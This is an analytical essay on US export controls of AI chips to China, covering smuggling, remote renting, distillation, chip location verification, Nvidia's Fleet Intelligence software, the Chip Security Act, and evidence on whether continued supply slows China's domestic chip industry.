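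A longer time horizon favors keeping the rival on one's own hardware. The Internet Governance Project doubts that AI has a finish line at all, and without one there is no critical period to protect. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues that denying China American chips will push it to develop its own and ultimately weaken American leadership. Someone who expects AI to spread through the economy over several decades, as electricity did, should worry more about that outcome than about a year's lead in 2028.

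Anthropic's paper complicates its own forecast by also describing a continuing contest with no finish line. In such a contest, a stronger Chinese chip industry in the 2030s would still matter unless the early lead grows by itself. Anthropic expects it to, because better models help to build their successors. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says this has already made AI advance "drastically faster" since about the summer. If he overestimates this effect, the timing argument is much weaker.

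### Smuggling, renting and copying

Critics also say that withholding chips doesn't keep much American compute from China. Feith cites an estimate that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle figure, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's compute. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives careers advice and covers AI risk, expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of China's AI compute by the end of 2027. Some of those chips are legal purchases, including more than a million graphics cards that fall just under the export limits, but the largest share of the compute comes from renting chips abroad.

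CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* argues that the smuggling and China's drive for self-sufficiency show that controls can't stay effective for long. Feith thinks the smuggling shows that the controls are hurting China. It does show that Chinese companies badly want the chips. But a shortage that smugglers can fill gives America little lead, so Feith's argument depends on better enforcement.

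Some evidence suggests that it can. 80,000 Hours reports that Malaysia began requiring export permits for AI chips after Washington threatened to restrict its supply, and that Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80%. Some of that trade may have moved to other routes. The November rule on remote access could reduce renting in the same way if BIS grants few licences.

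Chip controls do much less to prevent distillation. IFP's estimate implies that distillation erases about 6.5 months of the 13-month lead that America's compute should provide. ChinaTalk reports that Anthropic thinks its new safeguards have cut the data that copiers collect by 90 to 99%, but expects the copiers to find ways around them. If they do, withholding hardware will give America about half the lead that the gap in compute suggests.

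### Whether the lead would go to safety

American companies could use a longer lead to build faster AI instead of safer AI. Amodei has faced this objection since at least February 2025, when ChinaTalk asked him how he could support export controls after warning about races. He answered that the two were not really opposed, and that he was still concerned about a race. Anthropic's paper argues that when rivals are level, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind, while a country well ahead can slow down without falling behind.

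The paper also argues that Chinese labs take fewer precautions. As of last year, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results. In a test by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests that used a common method of getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that AI companies use America's lead to slow down, because he thinks an extra year or two of work on safety could greatly reduce the danger. In the same essay he asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. ChinaTalk's analysis suggests that America could slow down without losing its lead. Chinese labs learn so much from American models that if American companies held a new model back for six months, the Chinese would have about six months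 less to copy.

Neither government has accepted the bargain. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins". China's commerce ministry called the essay proof that America seeks "technological hegemony in AI", Stan reports, and the Chinese policy analyst Xiang Ligang objected that Amodei wants China's cooperation while trying to hold China back. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still wants Washington to seek an agreement with Beijing on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He may get the controls without the agreement or the slowdown, which would give American companies a longer lead but no more reason to use it for safety work.

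## The case for supply under conditions

Some people who worry about Chinese AI would still let China use American chips if the supplier can see where the chips are, limit their number, or end the access. Tao Burga works at the Institute for Progress, whose estimates of America's lead support the case for denial. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, he says with verification technology "you can have your cake and eat it too".

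Nvidia has moved towards this view. On 30 November 2026 it said it trusted Congress to decide which chips may go to countries of concern and "in what quantities" (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The timing was almost certainly deliberate, because Jensen Huang, whom the board had reinstated as head of the company 11 days after his resignation, was about to face Congress over how advanced Nvidia chips had reached China.

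### Older chips in capped numbers

The simplest condition is to sell an older chip and limit the quantity. The H200 rule of January 2026 does both. It covers only "approved customers", and Newsday notes that it excludes Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips.

How much a cap restrains China depends on how high it is set. David Feith's middle estimate of smuggled chips, 660,000 H100-equivalents, was about a third of China's compute, which implies a total near 2 million at the end of 2025. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, so selling China 200,000 H200s would have added a tenth to that total. Selling the 3 million that Chris McGuire considered would have more than doubled it.

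The actual rule limits sales to China to half the American sales of the same product. This helps keep American buyers supplied but doesn't hold China's compute to any chosen level. The House Select Committee's idea of capping China's total compute would do that, but it would first require an estimate of how much China already has.

The policy has led to few chip sales so far. A Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China by 24 February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). In November Nvidia said it had stopped selling them there, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks H200 sales ease China's shortage in the short term but do not appear to change its push to supply itself. If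 that is right, capped sales will not keep China as a customer, although they still limit how much compute it gets.

Congress may soon write part of the condition into law. According to Eastland, the proposed AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. A president could not then raise the limit on his own to allow those chips.

### Renting under licence

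If a Chinese lab that rents chips in Malaysia breaks the terms, the provider can close its account and rent the same chips to someone else, without having to recover any hardware. Until then, the lab's engineers keep writing software for CUDA, which is much of what supporters of supply want.

The provider can also see much of what its customers do. Cloud companies already record the type of chip, the hours used, how the chips connect, and the power they draw, for billing and maintenance (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). Software trained on such data has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. Providers could add up a customer's chip-hours and raise a warning as the total nears a legal threshold, without reading the customer's data or code.

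The 95% figure was measured under cooperative conditions. Ansari found no systematic test against customers who disguise their work, and accuracy falls when a customer spreads a training run over several providers. A regulator would therefore need providers to share records, and would need some assurance that they report even customers who pay well.

A lab that has finished training a model can keep a copy after the supplier closes its account and run it on other chips, including Chinese ones. A supplier who fears a particular model therefore has to act before or during the training run.

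Renting compute could still be the best-controlled form of supply, if Washington licenses it. In February 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology described restricting remote access as a shift from blocking shipments to managing the use of compute over time. The rule BIS issued in November 2026 will work that way only if BIS grants licences and attaches terms to them. If BIS refuses nearly all licences, the rule will simply deny access.

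Nvidia has told neoclouds, companies whose main business is renting out AI chips, to limit Chinese clients to 49%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*. In a large data centre, 49% can be many times the November rule's threshold of about 750 H100s, so a neocloud that follows this advice may still need a licence. The rule's legal basis is also unsettled. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, but it stalled in the Senate. The AI Overwatch Act has its own provisions on renting, and Nvidia now supports giving the rule a statutory basis.

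### How a chip can show where it is

A seller who can't take a chip back may at least want to know which country it is in. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) sets out the usual method:

1. The chip opens an encrypted connection to a landmark server, a trusted computer in a known place.
2. The server sends the chip a challenge, such as a new random number.
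3. The chip signs its reply with a private key that no other chip has.
4. The server checks the signature, which identifies the chip, and measures how long the reply took.
5. The server converts that time into a distance.

No signal travels faster than light, so the response time sets an upper bound:

distance ≤ speed of light × response time ÷ 2

Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. The division by two is there because the signal goes out and comes back.

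Suppose an exporter has a licence to send a chip to Johor, in Malaysia, across the water from Singapore. A landmark server in Singapore sends the chip a challenge, and the signed reply arrives 4 milliseconds later. Light travels about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip is at most 300 × 4 ÷ 2 = 600 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, and light would need more than 17 milliseconds for the round trip, so the chip can't be there. Signals in optical fibre travel about a third slower than light in a vacuum, so the true limit is nearer 400 kilometres, but the inspector can rule out Shenzhen without relying on that.

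If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the bound grows to 4,500 kilometres, which includes both Johor and Shenzhen. The chip may have been smuggled, or it may be in Johor on a slow connection. The inspector would have to repeat the test, try another server or send someone to look.

The method can therefore show that a chip is within a certain distance, but can't prove that it is outside that distance. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, a specialist named Grunewald says that officials "can rule out that the chip is further away". A smuggler can delay a reply to make the chip seem more distant, but can't make it seem nearer as long as the private key stays inside the chip. This makes the method harder to fool than one that relies on a device to report its own coordinates.

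Pinpointing a chip is harder, because internet cables don't run in straight lines and the equipment along the way adds delays. Several landmark servers can narrow the area, and records of past response times can help identify the most likely region. For a licence that only has to exclude China, an upper bound on the chip's distance from a server may be enough.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), a study from the think tank IAPS, reports that researchers have built a rudimentary version for the H100. It suggests that BIS could periodically ask exporters or their customers to have chips contact the nearest landmark server.

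IAPS treats a chip's location, its user and its use as separate things to verify, and response times help only with the location. The chip in Johor would pass every location test even while a Chinese lab rented it to train a model. The test also doesn't work on a chip that is switched off or disconnected, although an inspector can use a missing reply to decide where to go next. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, judged this the most effective and economical method in September 2026. Its main reservation, according to ynet's *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת?*, was that the method reveals smuggling only afterwards and can't disconnect the chip.

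### Nvidia's tracking software and the Chip Security Act

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia began requiring its neocloud customers outside the United States to adopt Fleet Intelligence, software that verifies which chips they have and where those chips are. The software's records support audits by the Commerce Department. It already covered more than 100,000 data-centre processors, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, and Nvidia said it would also check customers' sites after delivery.

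CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag*, which draws on The Register, explains how Nvidia's location-checking software works. Nvidia puts a digital certificate in each data-centre processor when it makes the chip. The software collects the processor's power use, temperature, configuration and network delay, signs the data with that certificate and sends it to an Nvidia server. Nvidia and BIS can then compare the result with the site named on the export licence.

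When Nvidia introduced its monitoring software in December 2025, installing it was optional. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, thought it unlikely to do much against smuggling because operators could simply decline. By early November 2026, Nvidia was reportedly requiring it of providers in Southeast Asia that wanted official partner status (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). Extending the requirement to every foreign neocloud would meet much of Jacobs's objection. Smugglers still won't install the software, but it can help reveal missing chips, since a company that bought 5,000 and can account for only 4,000 has to explain the rest. Nvidia said at launch that the software could not disable a chip or change how it runs.

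The Chip Security Act would turn Nvidia's policy into a legal duty for exporters of advanced AI chips. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026. The committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has diverted a chip. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that Commerce may choose among several mechanisms, including periodic on-site audits, so the Act need not lead to response-time checks. She also argues that audits should be random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspections are.

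The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, recalls Nvidia's representatives saying in private "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He says they never put it in writing. Nvidia's announcement less than three weeks later makes it hard to maintain that tracking is infeasible, at least for rough location.

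The Act was not yet law in early December 2026. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, became the last lawmaker whose approval its supporters needed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress still had to vote on that bill, though Eastland notes that it has passed one every year for half a century.

### Chips that limit their own use

Besides having chips report their location, a seller could limit how buyers use them. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes selling chips in fixed sets, or with limits on how fast they exchange data, so that buyers can't easily combine them into a large training cluster. It also proposes offline licensing, which restricts a chip unless it has a valid permission for its location or user. The seller could then renew the permission only while the buyer kept to the terms.

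Built-in limits on cluster size would let a supplier sell a chip that is good for running models but poor for training them. These limits would be harder to get around than the link-speed limit in the first US rules, but engineers would still have to make them secure.

Ansari rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. The table gives his ratings for five that monitor compute.

| Mechanism | What it could show | Readiness | Main difficulty |
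|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers' records | Who used how many chips, for how long | Usable now | Leaves out privately owned data centres |
| Software that classifies workloads | Whether a customer is training AI | Usable now with cooperative customers | Little evidence on customers who hide their work |
| Identity checks on customers | Who is behind an account | Near-term | Customers can split work among providers |
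| Power monitoring | Where large computing sites are | Usable now for coarse detection | Other heavy computing looks similar |
| Meters on the chip | How much arithmetic each chip has done | Needs research | No working prototype |

The meter is the most ambitious of these. In one design, about 10,000 small security blocks on each chip hold an allowance that falls as the chip works. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so all of them would use fewer than 400 million of the H100's 80 billion, or half a per cent. The difficulty is securing the meter, because the owner has physical possession of the chip and may be a government. The H100 already has counters that record its operations, but its makers designed them to find faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against an owner who wants to cheat.

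### Shared hardware as a means of checking AI limits

Supporters of AI safety have another reason to want rivals on the same hardware. Suppose Washington and Beijing agreed not to train models above a certain size without outside inspection. If both trained on chips with secure meters, each could use the meters' signed totals to check that the other was complying, instead of taking its word.

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, explain why chips suit this purpose better than anything else that goes into AI. People can copy data, algorithms and finished models at almost no cost, but chips are physical objects, and large clusters of them use a lot of power. A handful of companies also control the main steps in making chips, so a rule imposed on those companies affects nearly everyone who trains a large model.

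The same paper lists "decoupling" among the things that could defeat such rules. Controls on chips give the people they restrict a reason to find other chips. If Chinese labs came to train entirely on Huawei processors made by SMIC, Washington could use a meter in every Nvidia chip to track American and allied training, but not China's.

Haydn Belfield, one of that paper's main authors, later proposed a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). Members of the agreement could require security features in all of the latest AI chips because those chips are produced entirely within their borders. For example, they could require several parties to approve a large training run before it starts. The plan would be less useful if a country outside the agreement made chips that were good enough.

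On-chip enforcement may also take too long to deploy. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop it and four more years for enough of the new chips to spread. Work that began in early 2027 would be ready for a treaty between mid-2032 and early 2035. Ansari warns that the concentration of chipmaking, on which the approach relies, may not last much longer than that. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says only that new chips would need more than a year to replace much of the existing stock. The alternative is to fit devices to chips already in use, but inspectors would first have to find those chips through declarations, intelligence work and whistleblowers.

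If dangerous AI arrives by 2028, chips that can support a treaty will come too late to justify selling China hardware now. Renting offers more in the near term because providers already have records. The treaty argument is better suited to a longer contest, and unlike export controls, a treaty would require the United States to let Beijing check American labs too.

### The dispute over hidden functions

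China has already objected to the possibility of such functions. In the summer of 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, raised security concerns about the H20, and the authorities summoned Nvidia to confirm that the chip had no backdoor (a hidden means of access), according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's AI chips can reportedly be tracked*. American lawmakers had introduced the Chip Security Act a few months earlier.

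Nvidia said in a statement that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). It argued that hackers could exploit such features, which was also an argument against American politicians who wanted a way to disable exported chips remotely.

Unlike a kill switch, a location check gives nobody control over a chip and reveals only roughly where it is. Nvidia's software is also open source, and customers install it themselves and can audit it. But a buyer can't inspect a chip's 80 billion transistors to prove that it contains nothing else, and a government that already suspects the seller won't find the distinction very reassuring.

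The Chip Security Act would not require a kill switch, but a later law could. Supporters say the Act rules out kill switches, and Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause that forbids reading the bill as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". However, ynet reports that Foster plans to introduce a bill early in 2027 that would make a chip's operation depend on an active licence. Even if Beijing is wrong about the H20, it may have good reason to worry about later chips.

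A serious problem for conditional supply is that the more control a condition gives the seller, the less a Chinese buyer should want the chip. A ministry or bank might well choose a slower Huawei processor over a faster one that Washington could turn off. When Trump approved the H200, analysts already doubted that Chinese authorities would let companies buy it, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. Light conditions, such as location checks, might keep some customers, but a remote off-switch looks likely to drive China away.

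Buyers with less to fear from Washington may object less to such conditions. Richard Rudometkin, whose company supplies Nvidia systems from Malaysia, told Martin that the new rules risk "vilifying an entire region", but he would still install Fleet Intelligence if it helped his customers get their chips approved.

Renting avoids part of the dispute because it puts no American hardware inside China's networks. The Chinese customer instead has to trust a foreign data centre with its models and data, and accept that the service could end at short notice.

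Governments could also verify limits on AI even if China made its own chips. Large computing sites draw a lot of electricity and give off heat that infrared cameras can detect from a distance. Ansari says this could reveal undeclared data centres, though no published study gives the rate of false alarms. Power use alone can't show whether a site is training AI or running, say, a climate simulation, so inspectors would have to go inside to check.

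Checks might eventually cover the chips themselves. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, proposes neutral bodies that would verify how factories make chips, so that rival countries could trust hardware they did not produce. It finds that no single technique is enough and recommends several layers of checks. Ansari thinks the chips do not have to be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves evidence, which is roughly how nuclear inspections work.

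If such checks proved workable, Huawei's chips could carry meters just as Nvidia's could. A separate Chinese supply chain would then make an AI treaty harder, but not impossible, to verify. Washington would have to negotiate for inspections that it can now demand as a condition of sale, and Beijing would presumably want the same rights in American data centres.

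## Whether continued supply slows the rival's own chip industry

The Trump administration defends chip sales to China partly by arguing that they discourage Huawei from redoubling its efforts to catch up with Nvidia and AMD, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Trump's green light for Nvidia chip sales to China* (2025). Stewart Baker, a former official at the Department of Homeland Security and the National Security Agency, called it "a delusion" to think Nvidia's H200 chip could keep China dependent. Each chip sold adds to China's compute, and slower Chinese chipmaking would later offset some of that gain only if the administration is right.

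### China's plans before October 2022

China wanted its own chip industry long before it lost access to foreign chip technology. A national science plan of 2006 called for self-sufficiency in semiconductor technology. The government set up a large chip fund in 2014, and in 2015 it published Made in China 2025, an industrial plan with market-share targets for Chinese suppliers. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* lists some of those targets. Chinese companies were to supply half of the tools for 90-to-32-nanometre chips by 2020 and 30% of the tools for 20-to-14-nanometre ones by 2025. By 2030 China was to make its own extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines.

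Chinese chip buyers mostly ignored these plans. The government had pressed them for decades to buy domestic chips, but foreign chips were generally better. *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, a second CSIS paper, by Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell, says the government aimed for Chinese producers to meet 70% of the country's demand for chips by the end of 2025. They met about 30%. Chinese makers of chipmaking tools held only 10 to 15% of their home market before the allied export controls tightened.

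Chinese companies' attitude began to change in April 2018, when Washington restricted sales of American-designed chips to ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company. Pony Ma, the chairman of Tencent, said the incident had made clear that China could not compete without its own chips and operating systems, however advanced its mobile payments were. Beijing told local governments to "do everything in their power" to promote the chip industry. In 2019 the United States restricted Huawei too. That year the memory maker YMTC began a campaign to remove American technology from its factories, and more than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers worked on it full-time. No significant American control applied to YMTC at the time, so it was acting out of fear of future controls.

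Dividing the history at October 2022 is therefore misleading. Until 2018, the Chinese state wanted independence, but Chinese companies had little reason to help. From 2018 to 2022, many companies feared a cut-off but could still buy most foreign tools, parts and expertise. After October 2022, they could no longer buy the best of them.

### Money, mandates and demand after the controls

In May 2024 Beijing launched a $47.5 billion chip fund, more than twice the size of its 2014 fund, according to HSToday's *The Semiconductor Sanction Paradox*. That year it also reportedly ordered telecom operators to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027. Bresnick reports that the government has told data-centre operators to buy more than half of their chips from Chinese producers, and chip factories to buy half of their tools domestically. It has also used energy-efficiency rules to discourage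 purchases of some American chips, according to Just Security's *Selling AI Chips Won’t Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology*.

Private demand also shifted toward Chinese suppliers. Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market rose from 25% in 2024 to 35% in 2025. At least nine Chinese makers of AI chips have shipped or taken orders for more than 10,000 chips each, and Alibaba has reportedly delivered over 100,000 units of a chip said to be comparable to Nvidia's H20. Shivakumar and his co-authors at CSIS conclude that the export controls may be achieving what decades of industrial policy could not, because Chinese buyers now have a reason of their own to choose Chinese suppliers.

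The earlier CSIS paper is more sceptical. It found that research spending at the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers grew very fast from 2015 and somewhat more slowly after 2021. The paper considers it plausible, though not proven, that the controls of 2018 to 2020 made China want a domestic tool industry more, while Chinese toolmakers could still hire American experts and buy American parts. On this reading, the toolmakers were already absorbing almost as much investment as they could use by 2022, so the new controls added little motivation and took away the foreign help. The paper's data leave out Huawei's toolmaking subsidiaries, which publish no figures, and its market share figures end in 2023, before the rise that the later paper reports.

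Much of that rise is in chipmaking tools rather than chips. The US government kept restricting tools while it reopened chip sales, and offering H200s does not reassure a factory that fears losing its American etching machines. Even if restricting tools gave Chinese toolmakers their customers, selling finished chips may not take those customers away.

### What studies of companies and patents found

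Tom's Hardware's *China semiconductor patent applications skyrocket amid US export restrictions* reports that Chinese chip patent applications rose 42% in a year, from 32,840 to 46,591, but they might have risen nearly as much without any export controls. To estimate the controls' effect, researchers therefore look for similar companies that weren't restricted and compare them with the restricted ones.

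*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines a 2007 US rule that restricted exports to China of civilian goods with military uses. A draft of the rule covered 77 product categories, but officials removed 18 after a review. The study compares Chinese companies that had imported the restricted products with companies that had imported only the products officials removed, and follows both groups to 2013.

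Restricted companies' imports of the restricted goods from the United States fell by about 90%, and imports from other countries did not make up the difference. The companies' research spending rose by 49% relative to the comparison group and their patent applications by 41%. Domestic suppliers of the restricted goods increased their patent applications in the restricted technologies by 361%, but this was an increase of only 0.07 applications per supplier a year, from an implied base of about 0.02.

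When Liu and colleagues matched each restricted company with a similar one, the rise in patents remained statistically significant, but the rise in research spending did not. The restricted companies' sales also fell by about 3%, so they were inventing more but not yet doing better business. The researchers leave open whether the extra inventions led to lasting gains in productivity.

Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), in *Technological Decoupling?*, found nearly the opposite for a different kind of control. They studied the Entity List, which names organisations that need an American licence to receive certain goods and technologies. They compared Chinese companies listed between 2013 and 2019 with unlisted companies in the same sector that had similar patent histories. Listing cut a company's patent applications by about 10%, and by 14% after adjusting for quality.

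The whole decline came from companies that had previously worked with American inventors. Listed companies without such partners filed more patents than before. Companies in fields that supplied technology to the restricted fields also filed modestly more, while companies that built on the restricted fields' technology filed fewer.

Other studies of the period are just as divided. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* finds that listing raised companies' research intensity by about 17% the next year. Part of that rise may come from smaller sales, because intensity usually means research spending relative to revenue, and Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) find that listing cuts revenue. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) compares restricted and unrestricted fields of technology. It finds that American applicants' filings at the Chinese patent office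 fell by 12 to 40%, and that no other group's filings there, including Chinese applicants', changed significantly.

The evidence is more consistent for the Chinese companies that replace a lost foreign supplier. Liu's study, Cao's study and *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* all find that these companies patent more. *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* also finds that Chinese suppliers' shares gained about 3.5% more than expected when their customers were listed, while American suppliers' shares lost about 3%. Investors evidently expected business to move from the American suppliers to the Chinese ones.

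Huawei lost TSMC and its American partners, which should hurt it, as Cao's results suggest. It also lost Nvidia as a competitor at home, which should help it, as all three studies find for domestic suppliers. Selling H200s to China would bring back the competitor but not the partners. On this evidence, the administration is right that sales could hurt Huawei. But the studies mostly count patents, and Huawei lacks factory capacity and memory more than ideas. None of the studies tests whether a country that has started to replace a foreign supplier stops when the supplier returns.

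### What happened when Washington offered chips again

The best test of whether continued supply slows China's chip industry came in 2025. After the United States agreed in July to license the H20 again, China's internet regulator informally told ByteDance and Alibaba to pause new orders for it, according to Patria.cz's *Čína zvažuje omezení přístupu k čipům Nvidie navzdory Trumpovu povolení*, which cites the Financial Times. China also tightened customs checks and subsidised data centres that used Chinese chips.

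In December Trump approved the much faster H200 for sale to China. Chinese officials held emergency meetings about it and asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many they wanted. One proposal would have made buyers explain why a Chinese chip would not meet their needs. Another, described in Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025), would have required them to buy Chinese chips in a set ratio to H200s.

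Chinese companies wanted far more chips than either government allowed. House Foreign Affairs Committee records, reported in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*, show requests for 3.4 million advanced chips between December 2025 and May 2026. Washington approved 879,868, made by Nvidia, AMD and a third seller. Tencent alone received approval for 150,000, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD AI chip shipments*.

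Beijing was stricter than Washington. In July 2026, Chinese officials reportedly told several companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training models but should give priority to Chinese chips for inference (running finished models). The total might be fewer than 200,000, less than a quarter of what Washington had approved. By November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, according to *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000.

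Two unnamed people gave Reuters the figure of 600,000 H200s, which is hard to reconcile with American records that list the approved orders as not shipped. Those records cover licences only up to May, so the chips may have shipped later, before Nvidia stopped its shipments. That many chips would have added nearly a third to the compute China had at the end of 2025.

Large Chinese AI companies buy Huawei's chips, but many would still buy Nvidia's as well if Beijing let them. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price of a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that American rules allow, with a total list price of over $35 billion. This qualifies the claim that the controls brought private demand into line with state policy.

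### Two explanations for the refusal

Supporters of denial take Beijing's refusal as proof that it had already decided to supply its own chips. China had pursued that goal since at least 2006, they argue, so no American offer would have changed its mind. Supporters of supply say earlier denials led to the refusal. Washington had cut off ZTE and Huawei, then barred the whole country from getting the best AI chips, and then blocked the H20 for three months in 2025. After that, they argue, Beijing would have been careless to let its companies depend on the next American offer.

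Both explanations predict the same behaviour in 2025 and 2026, so the H200 episode can't decide between them. The years before the controls are slightly better evidence. China already had plans, a fund and targets for self-supply, yet its companies kept buying foreign chips. The Los Angeles Times reports that Jensen Huang told the Associated Press that Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls. So China had chosen self-supply as a goal before the controls, but it made its companies give up better chips for that goal only after the controls began.

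Even this does not show that denial caused the change, because in the same years Chinese AI chips became good enough to be worth protecting from foreign competition. In 2017 Beijing would have gained little by blocking Nvidia's sales, since Huawei had no comparable product to sell instead. A government set on self-supply might have waited until it had a usable domestic chip and then closed the market, whatever Washington did. China allowed foreign companies to dominate many industries until its own companies were ready to compete.

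I think neither side has the whole explanation. China's plan for its own chip industry came before the American curbs, but the curbs probably made Chinese companies and officials more willing to pay for it. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back* reports that analysts expect a similar effect from the November 2026 rule on remote access, with domestic chips becoming a priority instead of a back-up plan. A scholar who advises the Chinese government told the newspaper that he would rather see the American curbs as "a window period to grow ourselves".

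For American policy, the reason China turned to its own chips may matter less than the fact that it did, because a renewed offer of American chips has not undone China's plan or its distrust. The reason matters more to a country that has not yet cut off its rival. If China turned away largely because it was denied American chips, that country can still hope to keep its rival as a customer. But if China was only waiting for a usable chip of its own, continued supply would at best delay a rival's switch.

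### Why the market shares disagree

Estimates of how much of the Chinese market Nvidia has lost range from half to all of it, mostly because the estimates are from different dates.

| Estimate | Period | Nvidia | Chinese makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang | Before the controls | About 95% | Not given |
| Hutong Research | 2025 | 55% | Not given |
| Bernstein | 2025 | About 40% | Huawei about 40% |
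| Tom's Hardware | December 2025 | None | Not given |
| Bernstein, forecast | 2026 | About 8% | Huawei about 50% |
| TrendForce, forecast | 2026 | Not given | 50% together |

Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* says that Nvidia had lost its entire Chinese market share by the time Trump approved the H200. That describes one moment, whereas Hutong and Bernstein's estimates cover a whole year, and Nvidia still sold H20s for part of it. A company can make half of a market's sales in a year and still be selling nothing there by the end of it.

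Hutong and Bernstein differ by about 15 points for the same year. They may agree on the facts but measure market share differently, since it can be based on chips, revenue or compute and can include or exclude smuggled chips. The forecasts for 2026 are harder to reconcile. TrendForce gives all Chinese makers together roughly the share that Bernstein gives Huawei alone, possibly because the two firms expected Beijing to let in different numbers of American chips.

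These figures cover new sales, so they leave out older Nvidia chips that are still in use. They also leave out the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which Hutong puts at about 30% of their computing power. Much of Chinese AI can therefore still run on Nvidia hardware even when Nvidia sells almost nothing in China.

A fall in Nvidia's share is also weak evidence that Huawei sold more chips. Suppose Nvidia and Huawei each sell 400,000 chips in China, and Nvidia then leaves. Huawei's share rises from 50% to 100% even if it sells no more chips than before. Whether Nvidia's supply holds Huawei back depends on how many more chips China makes when Nvidia is absent.

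### Displacement

Displacement measures this directly:

displacement = domestic compute lost because of imports ÷ compute imported

If imports displace an equal amount of domestically produced compute (100% displacement), China's total stays the same. Above 100%, imports reduce the total, so a seller who wanted China to have less compute would have reason to sell.

In a single year displacement can hardly exceed 100%, because a buyer has no reason to give up two Chinese chips for one import of the same power. Over several years it can, because Chinese chipmakers that lose sales now may have smaller factories later. In an example with assumed figures, China makes 0.88 million H100-equivalents in the first year (year 0) and doubles its output every year if it imports nothing. Imports add 1 million a year but slow the annual growth of domestic output from 100% to 80%.

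| Year | Domestic output without imports (millions) | Domestic output with imports | Net effect that year | Cumulative effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| 1 | 1.76 | 1.58 | +0.82 | +1.82 |
| 2 | 3.52 | 2.85 | +0.33 | +2.16 |
| 3 | 7.04 | 5.13 | −0.91 | +1.25 |
| 4 | 14.08 | 9.24 | −3.84 | −2.59 |

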